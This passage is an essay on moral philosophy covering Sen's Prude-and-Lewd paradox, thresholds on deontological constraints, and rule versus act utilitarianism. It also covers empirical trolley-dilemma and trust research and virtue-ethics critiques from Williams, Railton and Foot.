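Rights can conflict with satisfaction even when nobody's life is at stake. Sen proved this in 1970 with an example about two people, Prude and Lewd, and a racy novel. Stanford's *Aggregation* sets out a version with one copy of the book and three possible outcomes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
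| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

Suppose each man has a right to decide whether to read the book. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, and he prefers that nobody does. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and he prefers to read it. So we should prefer Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, and nobody reading it to Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. If we also respect this unanimous preference, our ranking is circular, and every outcome is worse than some other.

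A satisfaction maximiser avoids the circle by overruling somebody. Suppose each man's first, second and third choices are worth 10, 6 and 0 to him.

- If Prude reads it, the total is 6 + 10 = 16.
- If nobody reads it, the total is 10 + 0 = 10.
- If Lewd reads it, the total is 0 + 6 = 6.

Maximising satisfaction requires Prude to read a book he doesn't want to read. If the two men's levels of satisfaction were different, it might require that nobody read the book, which would overrule Lewd. It would never result in Lewd reading it, because both men are more satisfied if Prude does. The same is true under any priority weighting that counts every gain in satisfaction as an improvement. Yet if we let each man decide for himself, Prude will leave the book alone and Lewd will read it.

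We could remove the conflict by filtering out preferences about what other people read. Prude would then not want to read the book and Lewd would, so neither would object to Lewd having it. But we would be ignoring preferences that both men have.

They could also make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. If people have rights, they can surely agree not to use them. But someone might then have to check that Prude was reading, which would intrude on his liberty. Sen's result also applies when they have made no deal.

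Nozick thought the mistake was to treat rights as part of a ranking of outcomes. In his view, people first use their rights to settle some facts about the world, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. Once Prude has put the book down and Lewd has picked it up, society has nothing left to choose. This avoids the circle, but both men would still prefer the same other outcome to the one they get. Anyone who accepts even this minimal kind of liberty must sometimes accept such a result.

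### When keeping a constraint means disaster

Suppose a hidden nuclear bomb will kill a million people unless we torture an innocent person. A side constraint with no exceptions would forbid the torture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* reports that Kant seems to have thought the ban on treating people merely as means was absolute, and questions whether this is plausible. Kant endorsed the saying that we should do justice even if the world perishes. An absolutist can say that keeping a constraint is right even when it is tragic. Nozick left open whether his constraints would hold in a moral catastrophe.

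Many deontologists give their constraints a threshold. If the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 1,000 lives, we may do it to save a million people but not to save five. Foot also did not claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, however much good it would do.

Anyone who sets the threshold at 1,000 has to explain why it should not be 900 or 2,000. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander showed that when the number of people in danger is just below a sharp threshold, endangering another person can make it permissible to kill someone. Suppose 999 people are in danger and we could save them all by killing one innocent person. We may not kill him, so the 999 will die. But if we put one more person in danger, we reach the threshold and may kill him to save all 1,000.

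A defender can add that people whom we endanger on purpose don't count towards the threshold. This blocks the trick, but it doesn't help if the thousandth person wanders in by accident. His arrival then means that we may kill one innocent person to save him and the 999 others. That is strange, but any sharp line will have nearly identical cases on either side.

Defenders can also say that the line is vague. We can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but we know that some men are bald and others are not. Similarly, five lives are clearly too few to justify the surgeon's operation, and a million may well be enough. Prioritarians also have to choose how much extra weight to give the worse off, and nobody thinks this shows that the worse off don't matter. These are good replies to someone who says there can be no threshold at all, but they are less useful to an official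 or a machine that has to act when 950 lives are at stake.

A *sliding scale* makes the threshold depend on how serious the wrong is, so we may break a small promise to prevent a modest harm but may kill only to prevent a catastrophe. This is more plausible than one fixed threshold for every wrong. It also makes the view look more like a sum that gives extra weight to our own wrongdoing. Some philosophers think deontology can be rewritten as a theory about the value of outcomes.

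It is also unclear what we may do once we pass the threshold. If a million lives justify torturing one person, may we torture a second to save ten more? A simple threshold sets the point at which the constraint stops applying, but someone who thinks we should still harm as few people as possible needs a rule for judging each further harm.

### Small risks of killing

The cases so far assume that we know what each act would do. In practice, almost anything we do could kill someone. A person who goes for a drive to look at the scenery takes a small risk of hitting a pedestrian, and few deontologists think this violates anyone's rights.

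The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2010 that an absolute ban on killing innocent people cannot deal well with such risks. If the ban covers any risk, however small, we can hardly leave the house, but if it covers only acts that are certain to kill, it will almost never apply, because even a murderer's gun might misfire. Banning only acts above a certain level of risk leads to a puzzle that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described in 2006.

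Jackson and Smith imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and whom we can stop only by shooting him. He may be a murderer, in which case we may shoot him, or he may have no idea what he is doing. Suppose the ban applies when there is more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. If there is a 3% chance that the skier is innocent, we may shoot. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different mountains, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 3% chance of being innocent. The chance that shooting both will kill at least one innocent person is

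1 − (0.97 × 0.97) = 0.0591

or about 5.9%. So we may shoot the first skier, and we may shoot the second, but we may not shoot both.

If the ban applied only to single acts, it would permit us to shoot 100 skiers under the same conditions, even though there would be about a 95% chance of killing at least one innocent person. Someone could also get around the ban by dividing one very risky act into several less risky ones.

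Applying the limit to all of a person's actions together avoids this problem but creates another. Someone who shoots the first skier may no longer shoot the second, though a colleague who hasn't shot anyone may. Jackson and Smith's critics could reply that each of us is responsible only for our own risks, but the ten people under the second mountain could object that their lives shouldn't depend on who is holding the gun. Someone who drove every day for long enough would also eventually reach the limit.

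In 2008 Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that a constraint protects each person separately. Shooting either skier carries a 3% chance of killing an innocent person, and the risk to one gives the other no further reason to complain, so we may shoot both. If both acts put the same person at risk, his chance of dying is 5.9%, and he can object to the two acts together. This view fits well with the idea that rights belong to individuals. But it could also let us impose a 3% risk on each of a million innocent people, which would kill about 30,000 of them on average, unless some other principle ruled this out.

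We could give up the cut-off and make the seriousness of a risk proportional to its probability. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as heavily as 100 other deaths. A 3% chance of doing so then counts as 3 deaths, and shooting the skier saves 10 people, so we may shoot. Shooting both skiers counts as 6 deaths and saves 20 people, so we may do that too. If we knew that a skier was innocent, shooting him would count as 100 deaths and would still be wrong. This gives consistent answers for any number of skiers, but only because the ban is no longer absolute. If the avalanche threatened more than 100 people, we would be allowed to shoot a skier we knew was innocent.

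## Rules that serve satisfaction, and doubts about counterexamples

Utilitarians generally do not want surgeons to kill healthy patients for their organs. They argue that real people produce more satisfaction by keeping firm rules than by calculating case by case, so a surgeon who cares only about total satisfaction should not even consider the operation. If a critic invents a case in which operating really would produce the most satisfaction, many utilitarians add that our feeling that the operation is still wrong is poor evidence that it is wrong.

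### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare described two levels of moral thought. At the *intuitive* level we follow simple principles, such as keeping promises and not killing, which we have learned so thoroughly that we feel guilty if we break them. At the *critical* level we use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to decide what to do when they conflict.

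Hare imagined an archangel who knows all the facts, reasons faultlessly and never favours itself. It could work out the best act every time, so it would need no principles. A "prole", at the other extreme, cannot think critically at all and has to take principles from other people. The rest of us are somewhere in between. Hare thought we should rarely try to reason like archangels in the heat of the moment, because that is when we are most likely to deceive ourselves.

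Suppose an employer makes 100 promises and is later tempted to break each of them. For 10 of the promises, breaking one would add 20 units to total satisfaction. For the other 90, breaking one would subtract 10 units. She correctly judges which kind she is facing 80% of the time. If she decides case by case, she will on average break 8 of the 10 promises she should break, which gains 160 units, and 18 of the 90 she should keep, which loses 180. She ends up 20 units behind an employer who keeps every promise.

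If she judges correctly with probability *p*, her result compared with the rule-follower's is

(10 × 20 × *p*) − (90 × 10 × (1 − *p*)) = 1,100*p* − 900

so she has to be right about 82% of the time just to break even. She does badly because there are nine times as many promises she should keep as promises she should break. Cases in which killing a patient would do the most good are much rarer still, so a surgeon who thinks she has found one has probably made a mistake.

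Hare, though, treats firm principles only as a decision procedure. In the rare case where operating would be best, a surgeon who refuses does the wrong thing, but she does it only because she has the principles a surgeon should have.

### Rules as part of what makes an act right

*Rule utilitarians* go further and think an act is right when it follows the rules that would produce the most satisfaction if people generally accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early version from the philosopher George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that rules should aim at the good of mankind, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

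Harsanyi defended rule utilitarianism partly because rules change what people expect of each other. Farmers, for example, will plant more if they are sure of keeping the harvest. Someone who considers one act at a time can easily overlook such benefits, because they come from people knowing in advance what others will do.

Rules can also help people coordinate. In one of Harsanyi's examples, 1,000 people support a measure, 800 will vote against it, and voting is a slight nuisance. If each supporter assumes that enough others will vote, each will conclude that staying home does a little more good, and the measure may fail. If the supporters are rule utilitarians, they ask which rule they should all follow, so they vote and the measure passes.

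In his version, Hooker chooses the moral code that we could expect to do the most good if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. He includes the burden of teaching the code, which rules out any code too long or too demanding for most people to learn. Under his code, people should also break an ordinary rule when this is necessary to prevent a disaster. In practice, the code would therefore look much like a set of constraints with thresholds, though the reason for the constraints would be different.

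### Ng on rights and welfare

Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, treats the ban on torture and the protection of personal liberty as *non-basic* value judgements, which we hold because of something else we value. In Ng's view, torture should be forbidden because allowing it would damage people's attitudes and social harmony, and so reduce welfare in the long run.

He thinks many critics of utilitarianism mistake such judgements for basic ones. At any moment, we seem to care both about how satisfied people are and about whether they are honest. But if honesty matters today because of the satisfaction it will bring later, total satisfaction across all times already includes its value, so adding more for honesty would count it twice.

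Ng offers several ways to test whether a right is independent of welfare. We can keep asking why the right matters, and he expects most people to end up talking about welfare. We can look at cases where rights conflict. When a Melbourne radio station sacked a broadcaster for racist comments, it had to weigh free speech against the harm of racism, and Ng thinks comparing the damage to welfare is a consistent way to do this. We can also ask who has the right. Animals, unlike rocks, have a right not to be kicked because they can feel pain.

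Ng tests the right to make contracts with a thought experiment. Suppose the Devil offers each person ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. If everybody accepts, humanity will die out in about a century, and Ng thinks we should then override the right unless doing so would be even worse. He argues that a right we should override to prevent disaster cannot be independent of welfare.

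That conclusion doesn't follow. I may break a promise to meet a friend to help someone who has been in an accident, but this doesn't show that my promise mattered only because of its effect on welfare. It may have mattered independently and been outweighed by something more serious. Ng's test counts against the view that welfare never matters, but not against the view that other things matter too.

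Ng also argues for welfarism directly. In a world where no being could ever be happy or miserable, he says, nothing would matter morally. Anything that mattered apart from its effects on feelings would matter in that world too, so he concludes that nothing matters apart from those effects. He adds that lying would not be wrong if people told lies as we tell jokes, to brighten their lives, and nobody minded or lost trust.

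Many people will accept his claim about the world without feelings. But the fact that nothing burns without oxygen does not show that oxygen is the only thing that burns. Similarly, promises might matter only among beings with feelings, and still matter for some reason besides their effects on those feelings.

### Rule worship and secret exceptions

Suppose the employer knows for certain that breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it, even after counting every effect on trust. In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused anyone who would still keep the promise of *rule worship*. If we have the rule only because it produces satisfaction, it seems strange to follow it when we know that breaking it would produce more.

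Hare can avoid the charge by agreeing that she should break the promise, while doubting that she could ever be so certain. Rule utilitarians have more trouble, because they hold that keeping it is right. Rajczi (2016) writes in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Utilitarianism* that many philosophers long thought this kind of objection was decisive, but that Hooker's answer has made that judgment less secure.

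Hooker answers that a rule consequentialist doesn't have to start from the aim of doing as much good as possible. She can accept the theory because it fits and explains our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do. This makes her view coherent, but she no longer thinks that total satisfaction is all that matters. She also relies on moral convictions as evidence, so she cannot dismiss them when they count against utilitarianism.

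*Rule consequentialism* (Hooker, 2003) also discusses the charge that the theory collapses into act-consequentialism. If "keep your promises" is a good rule, "keep your promises unless breaking one would do more good" might seem better. Adding such exceptions to every rule would produce a code that recommends the same acts as case-by-case calculation. The reply is that people have to learn the code and apply it. Someone who follows the rule with the exception has to judge each promise for herself, and the employer's results show how badly that can go.

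This reply depends on people making mistakes, so it is weaker for an agent who rarely makes them. But if her staff know that she decides case by case, they can't fully rely on any of her promises. In the table, the assumed loss to them is 3 units for each of the 100 promises.

| Employer | Result if nobody knows her method | Result if her staff know |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every promise | 0 | 0 |
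| Calculates, right 80% of the time | −20 | −320 |
| Calculates, right 95% of the time | +145 | −155 |
| Calculates, always right | +200 | −100 |

Even an employer who never makes a mistake does worse than the rule-follower if her staff know how she decides. The case for her following a firm rule therefore depends on whether other people can find out what she is doing, not on her own errors.

Sidgwick accepted the awkward consequence that an act can be right if it stays secret, even when it would be wrong to do it openly or recommend it to others. He added that utilitarians should preferably keep this opinion secret too. Bernard Williams called this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to that of colonial officials who have one morality for themselves and another for the people they govern.

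If discovery would reduce satisfaction by the same 300 units, the employer who is always right should calculate in secret unless she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that her staff will find out. For the employer who is right 95% of the time, the rule is better once that chance exceeds about 48%. These figures assume that an employer knows how accurate she is, but if she checks her judgement only against itself, she may never notice her mistakes. She would need an outside record of how her decisions turned out, which is hard to combine with secrecy.

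Ng says that a basic moral principle has to apply in all conceivable circumstances, so we cannot reject a counterexample just because it is hypothetical. He therefore does not reply that such perfect secret calculators don't exist. Someone who agrees with him and still wants to defend maximising total satisfaction has to explain why we should not trust our reaction to the secret operation.

### Explaining the intuition away

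The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer offer a psychological explanation. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the dilemma was like whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram than when it was like whether to turn the tram with a switch. In later work, giving people a second mental task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their other answers. Another team found that six patients with damage to a part of the brain important for emotion were unusually willing to approve of sacrifices like pushing the man.

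*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) summarises this research as showing that quick, automatic judgements tend to be deontological, while utilitarian judgements often come from slower, more deliberate thinking.

Greene and his colleagues also varied how the man falls from the footbridge. About 30% of people approved of pushing him, by hand or with a pole, but about 60% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Singer thinks evolution explains such differences. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close quarters, so we developed a strong aversion to pushing and hitting but not to throwing switches. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether someone kills by a method that was available a million years ago. If we set the aversion aside, we are left with the thought that five deaths are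 worse than one.

This is a *debunking argument*, which tries to show that we would have a belief whether or not it was true. Greene compares our minds to a camera with automatic settings, which work well for familiar scenes, and a manual mode for unusual ones. He thinks we have had too little experience of cases like the footbridge for our automatic reactions to them to be reliable.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the brain scans contribute very little to this argument. To conclude that we should ignore our reaction to pushing, we need the premise that pushing and using a switch are morally alike, which brain scans can't establish. We have to make a moral judgement, just as the deontologist does. Emotion doesn't always lead us astray either, since someone who felt nothing about other people's pain might judge much worse than the rest of us.

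A deontologist can also accept that pushing doesn't matter in itself but hold that using a person as a means does. Greene's results are consistent with this. Physical force affected people's judgements when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, but not when the death was only a side effect. Even when a trapdoor replaced the push, about 40% of people refused.

Another objection, from the philosopher Guy Kahane, is that if evolution makes our beliefs suspect, it is hard to see why the ones utilitarians need should be exempt. Animals that try to avoid pain survive longer, so evolution would have led us to think that pain is bad whether or not it is. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answered that evolution can explain why we care about our families and allies, but not why we believe we should care equally about strangers, so that belief probably comes from reason. But the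 belief in equal concern doesn't establish what is good for people, so utilitarians still need the belief that pain is bad, which has an obvious evolutionary explanation.

Kahane and his colleagues also doubted that people who approve of pushing the man are thinking like utilitarians. In 2015 they found that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person for many also tended to be less averse to harming others in everyday situations where nobody would benefit. Paul Conway and his colleagues replied in 2018 that concern for the greater good does contribute to these judgments, once we separate it statistically from a weak aversion to harm. We therefore can't tell from someone's approval of the push alone whether he cares about the five or doesn't much mind hurting the one.

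### The same dilemmas in 42 countries

If the reaction to pushing were just a local custom, we might expect it to vary between countries. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 people through a website in ten languages. Everyone considered three ways of saving five people from a runaway railway car.

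| Dilemma | How one person dies | Average approval across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The car moves to a side track and hits him | 81% |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, and his body stops the car | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes him into its path | 51% |

The order was the same in every country, which Awad and his colleagues take as evidence of basic features of how people think rather than cultural norms. The order also suggests that physical force is not the whole explanation, because fewer people approve of the loop case than of the ordinary switch, even though nobody pushes anyone in the loop case.

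Approval varied a good deal. People were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries with high *relational mobility*, where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations for the three dilemmas ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. Awad and his colleagues suggest that people who cannot easily replace their friends may avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. Their colleague Iyad Rahwan cautioned in a Max Planck Institute for Human Development release that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

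The participants were volunteers who had found the website themselves. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave personal details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. *Small-scale utilitarianism* also found high acceptance of utilitarian answers in a very different group, small-scale farmers in Nicaragua.

In the survey, 51% of participants would push the man, so a deontologist cannot claim that nearly everyone finds it wrong. But a utilitarian cannot attribute the reluctance to push him to one culture. Neither the 51% nor the common order of the cases shows who is right, since people everywhere can share a mistake, as they do with optical illusions.

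### Trust in people who refuse

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett suspected that we have deontological intuitions because they make us attractive partners. They told participants how two other people had answered the footbridge dilemma, then asked them to play a trust game, in which a player can send money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to send back.

In one study of 219 Americans, participants sent 63% of their money to a partner who had refused to push the man, but 40% to one who had approved. Given a choice, 80% preferred the partner who refused. The money was hypothetical, though the researchers later repeated the game with real payments. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Oxford study provides insights on morality trust* (2016) reports that the research had over 2,400 participants.

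Utilitarians approve of some harmful sacrifices, and they also think we should care about strangers as much as our own families. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) tested separately how people respond to each attitude. In a study of 953 people who could each send up to 30 cents, participants sent an average of 20.1 cents to someone who had refused a harmful sacrifice and 17.2 to someone who had approved of one. The difference came mainly from a dilemma about whether to inject lab assistants with several substances to find a life-saving vaccine, knowing that this would kill someone, and not from the footbridge dilemma. When the dilemma was about whether to help a relative or a larger number of strangers, the averages were almost identical, at 18.5 and 18.6 cents. People thought that someone who put strangers first would make a worse friend but a better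 political leader.

Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) found a similar split in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, an experiment on pandemic policy with 23,929 people in 22 countries. Participants trusted leaders less if those leaders endorsed harming some people to help others, but more if they endorsed helping everyone impartially.

These results support the utilitarian case for rules. If people withdraw their trust from anyone willing to sacrifice them, a satisfaction maximiser has a good reason not to be willing, at least where others can tell. But the size and even the direction of the effect on trust may depend on who is judging. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, gave participants versions of a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital. Among the 930 people analysed, both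 those who favoured the sacrifice and those who opposed it trusted people who agreed with them. Most favoured it, so on average partners who refused were trusted less.

Bostyn and his colleagues used only one basic story. They excluded 470 of their 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a confusing question, but their conclusions were the same with everyone included. They found the same pattern in a smaller pilot study that included the footbridge dilemma. Earlier studies had mostly used dilemmas in which the majority opposed the sacrifice, so a preference for people who agree with us could have looked like a preference for deontologists.

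People may also be wrong about whom to trust. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports that participants expected those who refused the sacrifice to be more trustworthy than those who accepted it, but that they were not more trustworthy in the paper's games. If so, a utilitarian has some reason to correct this mistake as well as to avoid the public's distrust.

### What evidence could settle

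We could test whether firm rules work better than case-by-case judgement by comparing how people fare in hospitals or workplaces that bind themselves to such rules and in similar ones that allow exceptions. If careful exceptions regularly did more good, even after everyone knew about them, the utilitarian argument for firm rules would be much weaker. A deontologist could accept either result and still think the surgeon's operation is wrong, because her objection does not depend on total satisfaction.

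The trust studies provide equally limited evidence about what makes an act wrong. Suppose we dislike sacrificing one person for many because people who felt that way found more partners. The feeling might then have spread whether or not it was correct. But people may have preferred those partners because they did not want to be used, and a deontologist thinks this is a good reason to object to being used. We need to know whether the reason is good before we can say the explanation debunks the belief.

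We might instead ask whether people still think the secret operation is wrong after they learn where the intuition may come from and accept every detail of the case. That would be a fairer test than asking for a quick answer, but it could not settle the matter. Some people stay frightened on a glass floor long after they know it will hold them. An engineer can check whether that fear is justified, but philosophers have no agreed way to check a moral intuition, including the intuition that five deaths are worse than one.

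## Character and motive

One surgeon refuses to take the young man's organs because it would be a terrible thing to do to him, while another refuses because she is afraid of prison. Both respect his rights and leave the same people alive, but few of us would want the frightened surgeon as our doctor.

Supporters of virtue ethics think character is basic to ethics, an idea they trace to Plato and Aristotle in Greece and to Confucius and Mencius in China. They believe a satisfaction maximiser is the wrong kind of agent, and that adding rules would not fix this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains that having a virtue such as honesty includes acting for certain reasons, so a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheats lose customers is not honest.

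### What a virtuous person would do

In *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, Hursthouse (1991) set out virtue ethics in the same form as its rivals, first stating what makes an act right and then explaining the concept used in that statement.

| Theory | An act is right if and only if | The idea explained |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | It has the best consequences | The best consequences are those with the most happiness |
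| Deontology | It follows a moral rule | A moral rule is, for example, one that all rational beings would choose |
| Virtue ethics | It is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances | A virtue is a trait that a human being needs in order to live well |

Hursthouse later specified that a right act is what a virtuous person would *characteristically* do, since even a kind person may snap at someone when exhausted. Her definition allows more than one right answer. If two virtuous women each have a father on life support, one may have the machine switched off while the other keeps it on, and both may act rightly. In some situations no act is right, because no virtuous person would have got into them.

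Critics doubt that virtue explains why acts are right. The good surgeon refuses to operate because killing the young man would wrong him, so the wrong seems to explain her refusal rather than depend on it. Some virtue ethicists accept that they need other moral ideas, such as what people can legitimately expect of each other. Others would rather stop talking about "right action" and ask only what is honest, cruel or generous. If the critics are correct, a standard based on character cannot replace rights, though we may still need good character to see when rights are at stake.

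### Whether there is a best outcome

Much of the appeal of utilitarianism comes from the thought that it cannot be right to choose a worse outcome over a better one. In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, Foot objected that it is sometimes permissible to do less than what is best overall. She also questioned what "best overall" means.

When we call something a good outcome, we often mean good for us or our side, as when a football fan welcomes a late goal. But we also say it is good that an earthquake killed fewer people than we feared, even if we know none of them. Voorhoeve explains that Foot returned the phrase "a good state of affairs" to this everyday use, where it describes the kinds of things a benevolent person should want.

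Benevolence is only one virtue, and justice and honesty limit what a good person will do to benefit others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) quotes her view that someone whose charity is limited only by his justice is "not less than perfect in charity". So the surgeon who refuses to operate does not lack benevolence. Foot also denies that the surgeon gives up a better outcome for the sake of justice, because she thinks there is no standpoint outside the virtues from which to call that outcome better.

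Harsanyi's theorem starts from the assumption that we can rank all gambles by how good they are overall. Foot's view challenges this assumption, because she doubted that any such ranking exists independently of the virtues.

But we seem able to compare outcomes even where justice is involved. Anyone would be relieved to hear that a mob had murdered one person rather than five. Foot can reply that this relief comes from benevolence, and that being glad of an outcome does not entitle us to bring it about by framing an innocent man. But then she seems to accept that bringing about a better outcome can be forbidden, which is the puzzle she hoped to remove. Her argument still shows that utilitarians have to defend the idea of a best outcome, which they usually take for granted.

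### George and Jim

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Williams described two men whom a utilitarian would tell to do something they find abhorrent.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the research more zealously.

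Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians, chosen at random after protests against the government. As a favour to a guest, the captain invites Jim to shoot one of them and promises to release the other nineteen if he does. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

A utilitarian will say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and that both answers are obvious. Williams thought the answer was wrong for George. He thought it was probably right for Jim, but not obviously right. He also thought the utilitarian reaches the answer about Jim without considering something important.

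Utilitarianism leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. Consequentialists accept *negative responsibility*, which holds that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we bring about. In Williams's example, Pedro will shoot twenty people if Jim refuses to shoot one himself. Williams objected that negative responsibility overlooks Pedro's own intentions, because Jim will not have made Pedro shoot them if he refuses.

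Williams used *integrity* to mean that a person's actions flow from the convictions and projects he takes most seriously. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of those convictions. A satisfaction maximiser has to treat it as one source of satisfaction among many, and to abandon it if a rival's enthusiasm means that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of anyone.

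Utilitarians may reply that they can count George's misery in the total. Williams answered that if taking the job is right, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and utilitarians have good reason to ignore irrational feelings. He imagined a majority disgusted by a harmless racial minority. If their disgust counts, it could justify removing the minority. A utilitarian can avoid this conclusion by excluding distress that depends on views he thinks irrational, but must then exclude George's distress too. Besides, George's guilt expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and he does not regard it as a discomfort for which extra pay could compensate him.

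Integrity alone can't settle the matter, because the rival may be just as devoted to weapons research. We need another standard for deciding which commitments deserve respect. The people the rival's weapons might kill could also ask why George's relationship to his own actions matters more than their lives.

Harsanyi's Pareto premise helps show how Jim's case differs from George's and the surgeon's. If Jim picks his victim at random, each captive's chance of being shot falls from certainty to one in twenty, so every captive has a reason to want him to accept. The surgeon's healthy patient has no reason to want the operation.

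Williams also mentioned the "apparently boundless obligation" to improve the world that utilitarianism implies, which is known as the *demandingness objection*. Under utilitarianism, a teacher who gives away a fifth of her salary still acts wrongly if giving another tenth would save a stranger's sight and she would have to give up only her holidays. Utilitarians can answer that a more relaxed morality is very demanding for the stranger, who would go blind. A virtue ethicist can say that a generous person gives gladly and still has time for friends and music, but this doesn't tell the teacher how much to give. She also can't simply say that her job is to teach, since Williams thought it was bad faith to suppose that our roles define all our responsibilities.

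### Acting from love

A maximiser might treat his wife exactly as a loving husband would and still disappoint her because of his motives. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes John, who is devoted to his wife Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to hear this, because she hoped he was acting for her sake.

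Williams gave a more dramatic example in a later essay. A man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he thinks that she is his wife and also that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". His wife would hope that the first thought was enough to make him save her.

Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, call a theory alienating if accepting it gets in the way of taking part properly in an ideal such as friendship, integrity or community. By this test, other theories may be alienating too. Railton's Helen supports her friend Lisa through a depression, then tells Lisa that she deserved the support after all she had done for Helen. Lisa may find this language of duty chilling. A hospital patient would be no happier to learn that her friend had visited because a virtuous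 person would. Virtue ethicists reply that a kind visitor is thinking about the patient's loneliness, not about being virtuous.

Railton thought a consequentialist could love people in the same direct way. He compared the consequentialist to a tennis player who plays badly because he is obsessed with winning. On a coach's advice, the player learns to enjoy the game for its own sake and plays better. He still wants to win and would give up the new approach if it failed, but he no longer thinks about winning during every rally.

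Juan, another of Railton's characters, helps his wife Linda because he loves her. He doesn't calculate, but he would try to live differently if he came to believe that his way of life did more harm than good. Railton calls such a person a *sophisticated consequentialist*. Juan might buy a ticket to visit Linda when she is unhappy, even though the money would do more good paying for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the visit may be the wrong act, though it comes from a character that Juan ought to have. Hare's two levels of thinking also allow a good disposition to lead to a wrong act.

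Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that the problem is the disposition governing the friendship, not just what the friend is thinking about. If Ben learned that a friend would drop him as soon as the friendship stopped serving the greater good, he might feel that they had never been friends. Railton answers that nearly all commitments depend on something, and that "contingency is not expendability". A couple may love each other and still separate if they come to believe both would be better off apart.

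What would end a commitment seems to matter. Someone can be a good friend even if she would leave a friend who became cruel, but it is harder to call her one if she would leave because a stranger would benefit slightly more from her time. Juan avoids the objection only if his love is firm enough to withstand small differences in aggregate satisfaction, but then it will sometimes lead him to do what he himself considers wrong.

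*The Alienation Objection*, an essay on a website about utilitarianism, adds another reply, which it calls the subsumption strategy. A utilitarian can care about Anne, and about every other person, for that person's own sake. The total is a way of keeping track of all these separate concerns. This explains how John could help Anne for her sake, but not why he should care more about her than about a stranger.

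In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), the philosopher Julia Driver defined a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. She thought a virtue need not involve good intentions or accurate knowledge. In her view, modest people underestimate their own merits, and modesty is a virtue because it makes it easier to live with others. A satisfaction maximiser could accept this definition and try to encourage whichever traits raise total satisfaction. But under this definition, honesty would no longer be a virtue if it stopped having good effects. A virtue ethicist would instead want to know what had gone wrong with the society.

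### What character adds to a decision

A maximiser chooses from a list of options, but someone has to draw up the list. The employer who compares two pay schemes for Ann and Ben may never ask whether Ben has been covering for a sick colleague, or whether there is a third scheme. A fair-minded employer is more likely to ask these questions before she compares totals. A maximiser also has a reason to look for better options, but the formula for the total does not show where to look.

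Character also affects which options a person takes seriously. An accountant who refuses £10,000 to falsify a report isn't honest if she is waiting for £20,000. For an honest accountant, the fact that it would be a lie is a strong reason against doing it, and she doesn't work out how much the lie is worth. Williams thought that some acts may not even occur to a good person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that honesty need not override everything else, so the accountant may lie for a grave reason, such as to stop a murderer from finding his victim, and still be someone who wouldn't lie for money.

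Rules don't settle every case, so someone has to judge whether a new case falls under them. Aristotle called the ability to do this well *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. It includes knowing what is likely to help people and which features of a situation matter most. Nice children often mean well but do harm because they lack it. Hursthouse describes a person who thinks she must choose between telling a painful truth and being kind. With more wisdom, that person might see that hiding this sort of truth is not kind.

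### Vagueness, circularity and situations

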